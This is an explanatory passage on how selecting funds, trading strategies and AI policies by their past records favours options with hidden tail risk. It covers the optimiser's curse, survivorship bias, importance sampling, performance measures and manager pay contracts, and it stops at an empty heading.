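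After ten trials, the averages of the 90 sound strategies still vary so much that at least one is nearly always above 1. By 50 trials, most of that luck has averaged out, but many hidden-tail strategies have not yet taken a loss. After 500 trials, a hidden-tail strategy can still win despite one loss, with an average of 0.70.

In this example, adding candidates in the same proportions makes a sound strategy more likely to rank first. If losses are independent, a hidden-tail strategy ranks first 83% of the time among 900 sound strategies and 100 hidden-tail ones, but only 16% of the time among 9,000 and 1,000. This is because a hidden-tail strategy can't score above 1, while the best score among the sound strategies tends to rise as more are added.

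That protection disappears if the wider search includes hidden-tail strategies with larger positions. A strategy that gains 2 or loses 300 scores 2 if its record contains no losses, which is more than ten standard errors above what a sound strategy earns. A search over many position sizes will tend to select the largest.

Repeated rounds of selection concentrate the risk. Suppose the examiner keeps the ten best strategies after 50 trials and makes ten copies of each for the next round, much as investors move their money into last year's best funds. If tail losses are independent, the first ten survivors include about six hidden-tail strategies, which become 60 of the next 100. About 36 of those will survive the second round without a loss, enough to fill all ten places. If a shared event causes the tail losses, the first round usually leaves either ten hidden-tail strategies or none. If it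 leaves ten, a single event can later ruin them all.

### The optimiser's curse

Even without hidden tails, the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person choosing should expect to be disappointed by that amount. For 30 such options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected disappointment at about 2.

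The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives a disappointment of 0.54 if the three true values are 1 apart and 0.07 if they are 3 apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from one third to 73% in the first case and 98% in the second. The original paper understated the disappointment in these two cases, giving 0.22 and 0.00.

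These examples assume independent errors. When developers score many models on the same test data, one unusual item can affect all the scores at once. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyzes this setting.

The ordinary curse is less harmful than selection for hidden tails. If the list contained only the 90 sound strategies, the top score would average about 0.85, which is 0.35 too high, but the examiner would lose nothing by choosing that strategy because all 90 are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's example, choosing the highest estimate is never worse than choosing at random. When the examiner's list also includes the ten hidden-tail bets, choosing the highest estimate is much worse than choosing at random.

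The standard remedy, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, also works less well. Smith and Winkler used it, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. In its simplest form, it moves each estimate towards the group average, and moves the least reliable estimates furthest. If V is the variance of the true averages across candidates and E is the variance of an estimate's error, the estimate keeps a fraction V/(V + E) of its distance from the group average.

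In the example with 100 strategies, the group average is 0.40 and V is about 0.092. For a sound strategy, E is 0.02, so an observed average of 0.85 shrinks to 0.77. For the 1 / −150 bet, E is about 4.5, so an observed average of 1 shrinks to 0.41. The sound strategy therefore correctly ranks first. But an examiner who estimates E from a record of the bet with no losses will get zero and leave its average at 1.

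### Survivorship bias in fund databases

Fund databases have a different problem, survivorship bias, because failed funds tend to drop out of the data. Euromoney's *Are hedge fund databases trustworthy* reports a calculation by the research firm Ibbotson Associates that hedge funds in the TASS database had a compound return of 16.64% a year from 1995 to March 2004. Excluding backfilled results, which funds supplied for the period before they joined, reduced the return to 14.74%. Including dead funds reduced it to 9.06%.

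Estimates of survivorship bias vary with the database and the period. *Hedge Funds* (2009) compared two large databases, estimated the bias at more than 2% a year, and found that funds disappeared mainly because of poor performance. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, found that TASS's merger with another database had introduced an additional bias averaging more than 5% a year. About 60% of the funds that TASS added between April 1999 and November 2001 had probably come from a list of funds still alive in March 1999.

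However, a fund that leaves a database hasn't always collapsed. *Recovering Delisting Returns of Hedge Funds* notes that 8.1% of funds a year stopped reporting to one database between 1994 and 2006, and that some of them were still in business. It estimates that the average return of departing funds after they stopped reporting was small, though that average could still include a few near-total losses.

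With survivorship bias, the losses have already happened, and a researcher can correct the figures by finding the records of the dead funds. In the example with 100 strategies, no records are missing, and the winner's tail loss has not happened yet.

Restoring the dead funds can still help if the examiner groups funds that follow the same strategy. The ten hidden-tail bets produce 500 trials in total. If their losses are independent, the group's average will exceed the sound strategies' 0.5 only 4% of the time. If one event hits all ten, the group still has a 60.5% chance of a clean record, so ten funds provide no more protection than one. The examiner also has to know which funds belong together, and a list of returns may not show this.

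### Unbiased estimates that usually pick the worse policy

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill study the same difficulty for AI policies in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*. They call a selection method fair if it is at least as likely to choose the best policy as to choose any other, and they show that picking the higher of two unbiased averages can be unfair.

In their simplest example, one policy always earns r, and the other earns 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. If r is 0.3 and p is 0.4, the second policy is better on average. But after one trial of each, the first will look better 60% of the time, because the second will have missed its gain. A short test also tends to favour the worse policy when that policy has a hidden tail, because it usually avoids its rare loss during the test.

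The problem can be much worse with importance sampling, which uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It multiplies the reward from each recorded run by a weight, the probability of that run's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

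Doroudi and colleagues tested this on a chain of ten positions. Moving left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where it earns 10 each time. The recorded runs came from a policy that moved left or right at random for 200 steps, so it rarely reached the last position. They used these runs to compare a short-sighted policy that moves left 99% of the time with a far better one that moves right 99% of the time. With 1,000 runs, importance sampling gave the short-sighted policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time. A common lower-variance variant did so about 95% of the time.

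Importance sampling can also favour policies that do well in short runs. In another test, half the runs lasted two steps and half lasted 80. One policy suited the short runs and earned about 1.4 on average, while the other suited the long runs and earned about 39.5. The median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The second estimate was so low because the weight of a long run is a product of many ratios and was nearly always close to zero.

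As one remedy, the researchers propose an algorithm that returns "No Fair Comparison" unless there are enough data. They concede that it will often do so because the inequality behind it is very cautious. For a choice between the 1 / −150 bet and a strategy that always pays 0.5, the inequality requires about 7,750 trials to guarantee that the better one wins at least half the time. For this particular bet, 69 trials are enough, but an examiner who doesn't know how often the loss occurs can't rely on that smaller figure.

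### How people learn about rare losses

People who choose from their own experience also tend to give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students each choose between two gambles in three of six problems. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons and could draw outcomes from each as often as they liked before making a choice for real money.

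One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read a description of the odds and 28% of those who learned them by drawing samples. Among the students who drew samples, all 12 who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected chose the gamble, as did six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

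Small samples explain much of this. The median student made 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button, and seven draws from that gamble miss the large loss 48% of the time. Across all six problems, 78% of students in the drawing group met the rare event less often than its probability implied. Students in this group also seemed to give more weight to recent draws. The payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, against 59% for the first half. A rare loss is unlikely to be recent, so people who favor recent draws can neglect it even after a long series of draws.

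Early bad luck has the opposite effect on people who stop trying an option after a poor result. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. People discover that they have overrated an option when they try it again, but they avoid options they underrate and so never correct the mistake. This biases them against risky and new options, including good ones. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but it also makes people persist longer with options that really are bad.

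The bias also occurs when learners only cut back on sampling an option. Denrell (2024) shows this with a small example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The final average is below zero 58.7% of the time, and its expected value is −0.141. This happens because one more draw does little to correct an unlucky start, whereas ten more largely dilute a lucky one.

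The bet that gains 1 or loses 50 is profitable on average, but a learner who quits it after the first loss has a 39.5% chance of quitting within 50 trials, even if they could easily afford to continue. Other learners will keep playing the bet that gains 1 or loses 150, which loses money on average, because they have been lucky so far.

Experiments suggest that neglect of rare losses is often the stronger effect. *On the decision to explore new alternatives* found that people explored too much when new options carried rare disasters, and too little when they carried rare large gains. Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, likewise found that the typical participant did not become risk averse, contrary to the hot stove effect. The payoffs in their experiments changed over time, so the finding may not apply to a fixed risk.

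### Experts chosen for accuracy

Choosing forecasters by how often they are right creates the same problem. Suppose a crash occurs in 1% of months. One forecaster never predicts a crash and is right 99% of the time. Another correctly predicts 80% of crashes but gives a false alarm in 3% of the other months, and is right 96.8% of the time. Over 50 months, the first has a 60.5% chance of a perfect record, while the second has about a 20% chance.

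If a missed crash costs 150 and a false alarm costs 1, following the first forecaster costs an average of 1.50 a month, and following the second costs 0.33. A bank that keeps promoting its most accurate forecasters could end up with a committee that never predicts crashes. The members' agreement would add no evidence that the bank is safe, because they would all be applying the same rule.

### Partial remedies

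A common safeguard is to test the winner again on fresh data. This shows when a sound strategy won by luck, because its second average will usually be close to its true one. But a hidden-tail winner has a 60.5% chance of another clean record over 50 new trials. A further 250 trials would expose it 92% of the time.

An examiner can also demand stronger evidence when there are more candidates. For a single strategy, the 1 / −150 bet needs 451 clean trials to pass a test that allows a 5% chance of error. To keep the total chance of error at 5% across 100 candidates, the examiner can allow 0.05% for each, which raises the requirement to 1,144 clean trials. For 10,000 candidates, it is about 1,840. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the examiner has to count every candidate tried, including those a fund manager or developer discarded before presenting the rest.

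Pessimistic selection chooses the candidate with the best lower limit on its average, instead of the best average. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for policies such as those that choose online adverts. Like importance sampling, it uses records of an old policy, but it replaces each weighted reward x with log(1 + λx)/λ, where a larger λ means more caution. If λ is 0.1, a weighted reward of 1 counts as 0.95 and one of 100 counts as only 24. This prevents a few heavily weighted successes from making a policy look good.

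The formula offers less protection against a hidden tail, because a clean record consists of ordinary gains, which the formula hardly changes. Sakhi and colleagues also assume that every reward lies within known limits and that the examiner knows how likely the old policy was to take each action. For a trading strategy, the first assumption means that the examiner knows the largest possible loss.

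Pessimistic selection can increase a hidden-tail strategy's lead if it assumes the same largest loss for every candidate. Suppose the examiner uses Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein limit and allows for a loss of 150 on each of the 100 strategies. The range part of the penalty is then the same for all of them, but the variance part applies only to the sound strategies, because a clean hidden-tail record has no variance. After 50 trials, the penalty increases the hidden-tail strategy's lead over a typical sound strategy from 0.50 to 0.88.

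Using a separate loss limit for each strategy corrects the order. If the examiner knows that the sound strategies' results must lie between −3 and +4, a typical sound strategy has a lower limit of about −1.1, while a clean record of the 1 / −150 bet has a lower limit of about −25.5. Pessimistic selection now ranks the sound strategy higher. Its lower limit is still below zero, though, so 50 trials are too few to show that even the sound strategy makes money.

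## Choosing a performance measure

Replacing the average with another common measure rarely helps before the tail loss has occurred, and some measures can look good even afterward.

### Seven scores with and without the loss

The table compares two 100-trial records of the bet that gains 1 or loses 150. One has no losses, and the other has one loss, which matches the true odds. The ratios are per trial and ignore interest.

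| Score | No loss | One loss |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 100% | 99% |
| Average result | +1 | −0.51 |
| Sharpe ratio | infinite | −0.034 |
| Sortino ratio | infinite | −0.034 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0 | 150 |
| Value at risk, 95% | gain of 1 | gain of 1 |
| CVaR, 95% | gain of 1 | loss of 29.2 |

On the clean record, all seven scores are as good as this bet can produce, so checking several of them adds nothing.

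The Sortino ratio divides the average result by the downside deviation, which counts only results below a target, here zero. It can be infinite even when the Sharpe ratio isn't. For example, results that alternate between 0.5 and 1.5 have a Sharpe ratio of 2 and an infinite Sortino ratio.

Later gains don't reduce a fund's maximum drawdown, but the drawdown can only stay the same or grow as the record gets longer, so the measure favours funds that have just started.

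Value at risk at 95% is the loss that results should exceed no more than 5% of the time. The loss of 150 has a probability of only 1%, so value at risk would be the same if the loss were 150 million. CVaR averages the worst 5% of results. Here those are one loss of 150 and four gains of 1, so CVaR is (−150 + 4)/5 = −29.2. It reflects the size of the loss once the loss is in the record, but the worst 5% of five years of monthly returns is only three months.

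Negative Sharpe ratios are hard to interpret. The fund-rating company Morningstar (2023) points out that if two funds have the same negative average return after subtracting the risk-free interest rate, the more volatile one gets the higher ratio.

*Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio* (2011) shows that a fund can have a high Sharpe ratio even after losing everything. Suppose a fund gains 10% in each of 100 months and loses 100% in the next. Its average monthly return is 8.9% and its standard deviation is 10.9%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.82 a month, or 2.8 a year, compared with 1.94 for Lo's put-selling fund. The Sharpe ratio uses a simple average of the returns, but investors' money compounds, so the last month leaves anyone still invested with nothing. The Sortino ratio has the same fault because it also uses a simple average.

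### Raising the Sharpe ratio without skill

The Sharpe ratio treats unusually large gains as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which half of the shares in each industry would do better. From 1981 to 1999, betting on the better half against the worse would have earned an average of 64% a year, with no losing years. Its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because the size of the gains varied.

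A manager can raise a strategy's Sharpe ratio by giving up large gains. A strategy that gains 1 with 90% probability and 10 with 10% probability has a ratio of 0.70. Cutting the larger gain to 2 raises the ratio to 3.67, even though the investor never earns more and sometimes earns less. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) removes this incentive by giving each strategy the highest ratio it could reach by discarding gains. This adjustment doesn't account for a tail loss that is missing from the track record.

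Selling the large gains is better still, because the proceeds raise the average. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the best way to do this for a manager with no forecasting skill who can trade options at every strike price. Their solution uses risk-neutral probabilities, the probabilities implied by market prices. Ignoring interest, if a contract that pays $1 in a crash costs 10 cents, the crash has a risk-neutral probability of 10%, even if its true probability is 5%.

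Let pᵢ be the true probability of outcome i and p̂ᵢ its risk-neutral probability. For an average return of x̄ above interest, the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio is

xᵢ = x̄ + γ(1 − p̂ᵢ/pᵢ), where γ = x̄/(Σ p̂ᵢ²/pᵢ − 1).

The payoff is linear in the ratio p̂ᵢ/pᵢ. For a given average payoff, the manager wants the smallest variance possible within the fund's budget. A loss in outcome i adds to the variance in proportion to pᵢ, but the manager is paid for accepting it in proportion to p̂ᵢ. The manager therefore does best to take large losses where p̂ᵢ/pᵢ is highest, which is usually in a crash, when investors most want insurance.

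In a boom the ratio falls towards zero but can't go below it, so the gain can't exceed x̄ + γ. In their main model, the ratio can rise without limit in a crash, and so can the loss. The table applies their formula to one of their examples, an index with an expected return of 15% a year, volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%.

| Index return over the year | Return with the best payoff |
|---|---|
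| −30% | −107% |
| −20% | −43% |
| −10% | −11% |
| 0% | +7% |
| +10% | +17% |
| +20% | +23% |
| +40% | +29% |
| Any higher return | below +36% |

In the model, the index falls by 30% or more about once in 2,000 years. The S&P 500 fell by 38% in 2008.

A manager needs only a couple of options to get most of the benefit:

| Holding | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 0.631 |
| Index, with one type of call sold | 0.731 |
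| Index, with one type of put and one type of call sold | 0.743 |
| Best possible payoff | 0.748 |

For each unit of the index, the third version sells 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below the starting level and 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above it. Someone who considered an ordinary index fund the best payoff would credit the manager with almost 2 percentage points of extra return a year. The ratio increases more when the index has a higher expected return, rising from 0.923 to 1.311 at an expected return of 20%. With returns measured over a month instead of a year, the ratio in the original example rises only from 0.192 to 0.194.

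These are true ratios, which include crashes at their modelled frequency, so the gain from manipulation alone is fairly modest. A track record with no crash in it can overstate the ratio far more. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a manager who sells one out-of-the-money option and keeps the fund in risk-free assets. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a positive return with no variation, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite. Because there is some chance of this, the expected ratio is infinite too.

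### Why leverage should rise after poor results

Goetzmann and colleagues also considered a manager partway through the measurement period. Suppose the fund has earned an average of x̄ₕ above interest, with a Sharpe ratio of Sₕ, and the best ratio available from now on is S. If x̄ₕ is positive, the manager should choose enough leverage to make the future average

x̄ₕ(1 + 1/Sₕ²)/(1 + 1/S²).

If S is 0.6 and the standard deviation so far is 15%, a manager who has averaged 14% should now aim for 8%, and one who has averaged 2% should aim for 30%. Higher returns can still lift the average after a poor start, but after a good one they would mostly add variation. If the average so far is zero or negative, the formula no longer applies. More leverage then always helps, though a moderate amount brings most of the benefit.

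Investors gain nothing from this extra risk. According to Goetzmann and colleagues, the evidence on whether managers behave this way is mixed. One study found that mutual funds became more volatile after a poor first half of the year, but another disputed that finding using daily data.

### Why a CVaR limit may not restrain a trader

Banks also use value at risk and CVaR to limit what a trader may do. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) cites earlier work by Armstrong and Brigo, which found that neither limit restrains a trader who cares little about extreme losses. This may describe a trader who could lose a job and a bonus while the bank loses billions.

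The cause is again the gap between true and risk-neutral probabilities. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.1%, but the market prices it as if it were 3%. Someone who insures $100 against it gains $3 or loses $97. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of a 0.1% chance of losing $97 and a 4.9% chance of gaining $3, so the CVaR, which is their average, is a gain of $1. If the person insures $100,000 instead, the CVaR improves to a gain of $1,000, while the possible loss grows to $97,000.

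*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the fault to the fact that CVaR scales in proportion to the position. A portfolio with a CVaR of zero or better therefore passes at any size. In this example, CVaR is zero or better whenever the risk-neutral probability is at least 20 times the true one. That ratio is extreme, but the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices allows it for sufficiently rare outcomes.

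Two papers propose remedies. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* finds that the limits become effective again if the bank applies them continuously instead of only at the start. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong, 2017) finds that a limit can work if it gives larger losses more weight, even if the weight increases only modestly. Both remedies require a good estimate of the probability of disaster, which past results may not provide.

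### The manipulation-proof measure

In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch set out to find a score that managers couldn't raise by such methods. Rácz lists four conditions it must satisfy:

- It gives each fund a single score.
- The score depends on percentage returns, not on the size of the fund.
- A manager without information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, but a manager with information can.
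- It is consistent with standard theory about how markets price risk.

These conditions lead to the formula

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + r₀ₜ))^(1−ρ)].

Here rₜ is the fund's return in period t, r₀ₜ is the interest rate, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. ρ is the investor's dislike of risk, usually set between 2 and 4. The score is the certain, continuously compounded annual return above interest that such an investor would like as much as the fund's actual returns.

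A higher return always improves the score, so a manager gains nothing by discarding good results. Large losses count for more than gains of the same size, so leverage alone doesn't help. Each period enters the sum separately, so earlier results give a manager no incentive to change leverage.

To see how it works, take a fund that gains 0.5% in 99% of months and loses 49.5% in the others, which is a fair bet. Let ρ be 3 and ignore interest. Inside the brackets, a winning month then counts as 1.005⁻² = 0.990 and a losing month as 0.505⁻² = 3.921. In a five-year record with one loss, the average is

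(59 × 0.990 + 3.921)/60 = 1.039.

The score is −6 × ln 1.039 = −0.23, or −23% a year. Losing everything in any month would make the score minus infinity, even for a fund that had gained 10% in each of the previous 100 months.

Keeping the money in cash scores zero. The bet scores about −11% a year, averaged over all possible five-year records, so a manager without information should expect to lower the score by taking the bet. In this example, the measure works as its inventors promised.

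But 54.7% of those five-year records are clean, and each scores +6.0%. A fund that earned a safe 0.5% every month would have the same returns, so any formula that uses only returns would give both the same score.

### The measure in use

Morningstar uses almost the same measure for its star ratings of funds. It sets the equivalent of ρ to 3, requires at least 36 months of returns and gives five stars to the top 10% of funds in each category. It relies on past returns instead of forecasts.

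In June 2016 the LJM Preservation and Growth Fund had a five-star Morningstar rating. According to LJM Funds Management's *LJM Preservation & Growth Fund Passes Three-Year Anniversary; Garners 5-Star Morningstar Rating* (2016), two of its share classes ranked sixth and eighth out of 163 funds in their category. The rating may have accurately summarized the fund's first three years, but those years included no loss like the one that destroyed the fund in 2018.

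The penalty can also be small when the record does show some tail risk. Maillard's *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (2017) simulates returns with varying skewness. With ρ at 3 and volatility of about 21% a year, ordinary variation lowers the score by about 6.5 percentage points. Lowering skewness by one unit increases that penalty by only 3%, or about 0.2 points. The effect grows quickly with volatility and with ρ, and Maillard notes that 2 or 3 is low among the usual estimates of risk aversion. The simulations cover moderate skewness, not the near-total losses that the measure penalizes severely.

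In 2010, Stephen Brown and others turned the measure into a warning sign called the doubt ratio. Rácz explains that it is approximately 1 + 2x̄/s², where x̄ is the average return above interest and s² is its variance. This is roughly the value of ρ at which an investor would be indifferent between the fund and cash. An extremely high value suggests that the record is too smooth to believe. Among 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of these.

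A fund that averages 1% a month above interest with a standard deviation of 1% has a doubt ratio of 201, so this check would flag some clean records that the other scores reward. It would miss Lo's put-selling fund because that fund's ordinary months were volatile. If interest was about 5% a year, the fund's average return and Sharpe ratio imply a doubt ratio of only about 20. A fund can also have a high ratio because its manager smooths the reported returns, or because it honestly earns very steady income.

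### A test that allows for an unseen loss

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) shows how much a fund would have to grow to rule out a lucky run. The test subtracts interest and the part of the return explained by the market, then compounds what is left. That compounded return must amount to 20-fold growth to conclude at the 5% level that the manager has skill.

The reasoning is the same as for the betting intervals, where a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in twenty chance of turning $1 into $20. At 1% a month, 20-fold growth takes 302 months, as many as the limit based on a known maximum loss required. The test doesn't work for an account that can end in debt, unless insurance caps the loss.

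Foster and colleagues tried their test on a hypothetical fund that holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by selling options. In each six-month period, the fund has about a 2% chance of going bankrupt. If the record contains no bankruptcy, the usual test of skill gives a t-statistic of 17, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of skill. Under their test, a manager with no skill would have up to a 14% chance of doing as well.

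The examiner must choose the end date in advance. In another example, a fund bets on the market with double leverage from 1926 to mid-1968, then bets against it with double leverage until 2010. Its correlation with the market over the whole period is zero, so the adjustment for market exposure removes nothing. By mid-1968 the fund has grown 226-fold, and an examiner who stopped there would mistake leverage for skill.

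Because the test is conservative, real skill is harder to prove. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway passes at the 5% level on its record from 1976 to 2010, with a p-value of 0.013. Applying the test to leveraged copies of the investment makes it more powerful and lowers the p-value to 0.00095. But Foster and colleagues chose Berkshire because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 shares, correcting for selection raises the p-value to 0.475, which is not significant.

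## Setting pay that does not reward hidden risk

Pay tied to results gives managers a reason to run hidden-tail strategies deliberately. This adds to the risk that an investor who picks the best of many records will choose one by accident. Many hedge funds charge "two and twenty", a yearly fee of 2% of the money they manage plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. The 20% fee works like a call option, because the manager shares in the gains and pays nothing back after a loss.

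### Oz's fund

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager called Oz who has no forecasting skill and starts a fund with $100 million. He promises to beat one-year Treasury bills, which yield 4%, by at least 10 percentage points a year.

Each year Oz sells binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. His options pay $1 million each if the S&P 500 rises by more than a certain amount, which he sets so that the market puts the chance at 10%. The fair price is therefore $100,000. Oz keeps enough in Treasury bills to pay every buyer, so he never borrows or faces a margin call. If he sells c options, he has 100 + 0.1c million dollars and may owe c million, so

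c = 100 + 0.1c, which gives c ≈ 111.

In nine years out of ten, the options expire worthless, the $111.1 million in Treasury bills grows to about $115.5 million, and investors earn 15.5% before fees. In the tenth, Oz pays out $111 million and leaves them with the interest, about $4.5 million. He has a 0.9^5 = 59% chance of going five years without a payout.

If the first year is clean, Oz earns $2 million for managing the money and $2.3 million for beating the benchmark. After fees, the fund grows by 11.2%, which almost exactly offsets the 10% chance that it fails. His expected fees from clean years are therefore about $3.9 million in each of the five years, or just over $19 million in total. His investors can expect about 0.4% a year after fees, compared with the 4% they could have earned by holding the Treasury bills themselves.

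Oz's fund fails in a very good year for shares, so an investor who asked only how it would do in a market crash would find nothing wrong.

### Copying any record

Foster and Young proved that the same trick can copy almost any record. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies the benchmark's result by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, with every factor at least 1. A manager with no skill can produce exactly the same series with probability

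1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

Beating the benchmark by 10% a year for five years gives a product of 1.10^5 = 1.61, so the probability is 1/1.61, or 0.62. Oz's chance is slightly lower because he beats the benchmark by about 11% a year.

To see why, suppose the benchmark is cash that earns no interest, and the fund starts the year worth w with a target growth factor of x. The manager sells xw binary options, each of which pays $1 with probability 1 − 1/x. At a fair price, the sale raises xw(1 − 1/x) = (x − 1)w, so the fund now holds xw, just enough to pay every buyer. With probability 1/x, the options expire worthless and the fund has grown by the target factor. Otherwise, it is left with nothing. If the manager repeats this each year, the probability of meeting every target is the product of the yearly probabilities. The theorem also covers benchmarks that rise and fall, such as a share index.

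An imitator without skill can't do better than this, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game can't have more than an s/M chance of turning s units into M. The table gives Foster and Young's figures for the chance of copying a record without failing.

| Return above benchmark, per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
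| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports don't help, because an imitator who must show daily results needs a smaller gain each day, and those gains compound to the same total over five years.

The proof assumes that investors see only the returns and that the manager can sell the options at a fair price. The second assumption matters little. If buyers paid only 90% of the fair price, the chance of copying a 10% excess return for five years would drop from 62% to 59%.

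If a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, an unskilled imitator with the same contract can expect to earn at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees.

Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, calculate how long an investor would need to tell a skilled manager from an imitator. If the investor starts out thinking the two equally likely and then sees returns 8% above the market every year, it takes about 38 years to be 95% sure that the manager is skilled. By then the fund has outgrown the market 19-fold, close to the 20-fold growth that the test by Foster, Stine and Young requires.

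### Postponed bonuses and clawbacks

Banks often postpone bonuses for three to five years so that later losses can still reduce them. Noe and Young test this on a hypothetical trader, McCoy, who runs a $500 million fund. He holds the S&P 500 and once a year sells options that have a 5% chance of wiping out the fund. In a year when that doesn't happen, he beats the index by about 5% and earns 20% of the difference, or 1% of the fund.

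If the bank pays him annual bonuses, he collects 5% of the fund over five clean years. If it instead pays one bonus at the end, his excess return has compounded to 28% and he collects 5.6%. He has a 77% chance of completing five clean years. On these figures his expected bonus is about 4.3% of the fund under either plan, so the delay mainly makes him wait longer for his money.

A clawback lets the employer take back a bonus after a later loss. If McCoy took the same risk for ten years and every bonus stayed open to clawback throughout, he would still have a 60% chance of keeping them all.

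Some banks have proposed paying bonuses in contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares if the bank gets into serious trouble. Noe and Young object that such bonds pay more interest when conversion is more likely. If the market prices the bonds correctly, the extra interest makes up for that risk, so managers whose bonuses grow with the bank's returns still gain by taking more risk.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, calculated bounds on the share of skilled managers' fees that imitators can capture. They found that this share remains substantial even with postponed pay, clawbacks or penalties. They contrasted pay contracts with performance measures, some of which nobody can manipulate. One such measure can give a fund a score of minus infinity after a total loss, but no contract can take an infinite sum from a manager.

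### Why penalties deter skilled managers too

Suppose investors ask a manager to deposit $1 million, which they will keep if the fund fails. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 10% a year could invest that $1 million privately and be $610,000 ahead of the benchmark after five years. The job is worth taking only if the fee is more than $610,000.

An imitator has a 62% chance of earning the fee and a 38% chance of losing the deposit. The imitator breaks even when 0.62 times the fee equals the expected deposit loss of $380,000, so the fee must be about $610,000, the same as for the skilled manager. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore also attracts the imitator, and a larger deposit raises the required fee equally for both.

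The same holds for any record. Let P be the product of the target factors, δ the deposit and φ the fee. The skilled manager accepts if

φ > δ(P − 1),

and the imitator accepts if

φ/P > δ(1 − 1/P).

Multiplying the second condition by P gives the first.

This exact match depends on two debatable assumptions. The first is that the imitator cares only about the average result. Most people would want extra pay for a 38% chance of losing $1 million, so a real penalty would deter some imitators. The second is that the skilled manager can earn the same return on the deposit alone. A strategy that needs $100 million and a team of analysts won't work with $1 million, so its manager might accept a lower fee than an imitator would. However, real skilled managers, unlike the one in the model, sometimes fail, so they would want more pay before risking a deposit.

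Noe and Young conclude that only severe personal penalties work. A prison sentence ties up no money, so the argument about deposits doesn't apply to it. But McCoy has broken no law. He took a risk in the hope of a profit, which is what banks employ traders to do, and he can say afterwards that the loss seemed very unlikely.

### Payment dates that depend on results

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful about contracts. In their model, investors judge a manager's skill from past returns and move their money accordingly, and the manager can secretly add any gamble to the portfolio. In a simplified version, the manager does best by selling disaster insurance and adding random variation to the premiums so that investors can't recognise the trade, even if they check for suspiciously smooth returns.

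The temptation to gamble is strongest for impatient managers and for those whose skill would still work with much more money, since a good reputation is worth more to them. It is also stronger when skilled managers earn high returns for the risk they take, because each good result is then more convincing to investors. In the model, "fallen stars", who looked promising and then had disappointing returns, are especially likely to gamble.

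Makarov and Plantin first examine the high-water mark, a common rule under which the manager earns a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak. The rule removes the temptation to gamble as long as investors don't add or withdraw money in response to results. When investors can move their money, a lucky gamble can also attract new clients, and the rule no longer works in general.

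The paper's own contract postpones pay to dates that depend on the manager's cumulative performance. It also adjusts the promised amount so that it always at least matches what the manager could earn elsewhere. In the model, this completely removes the incentive to gamble.

The contract works because a gamble can mislead investors only for a time. This is consistent with Foster and Young's table, where the chance of copying a 10% excess return falls from 62% after five years to 15% after twenty. But the contract's success depends on returns eventually revealing the manager's skill, and on both sides being able to keep to a long contract. If the tail loss is rare enough, revealing that skill could take longer than a career.

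### The manager's own money

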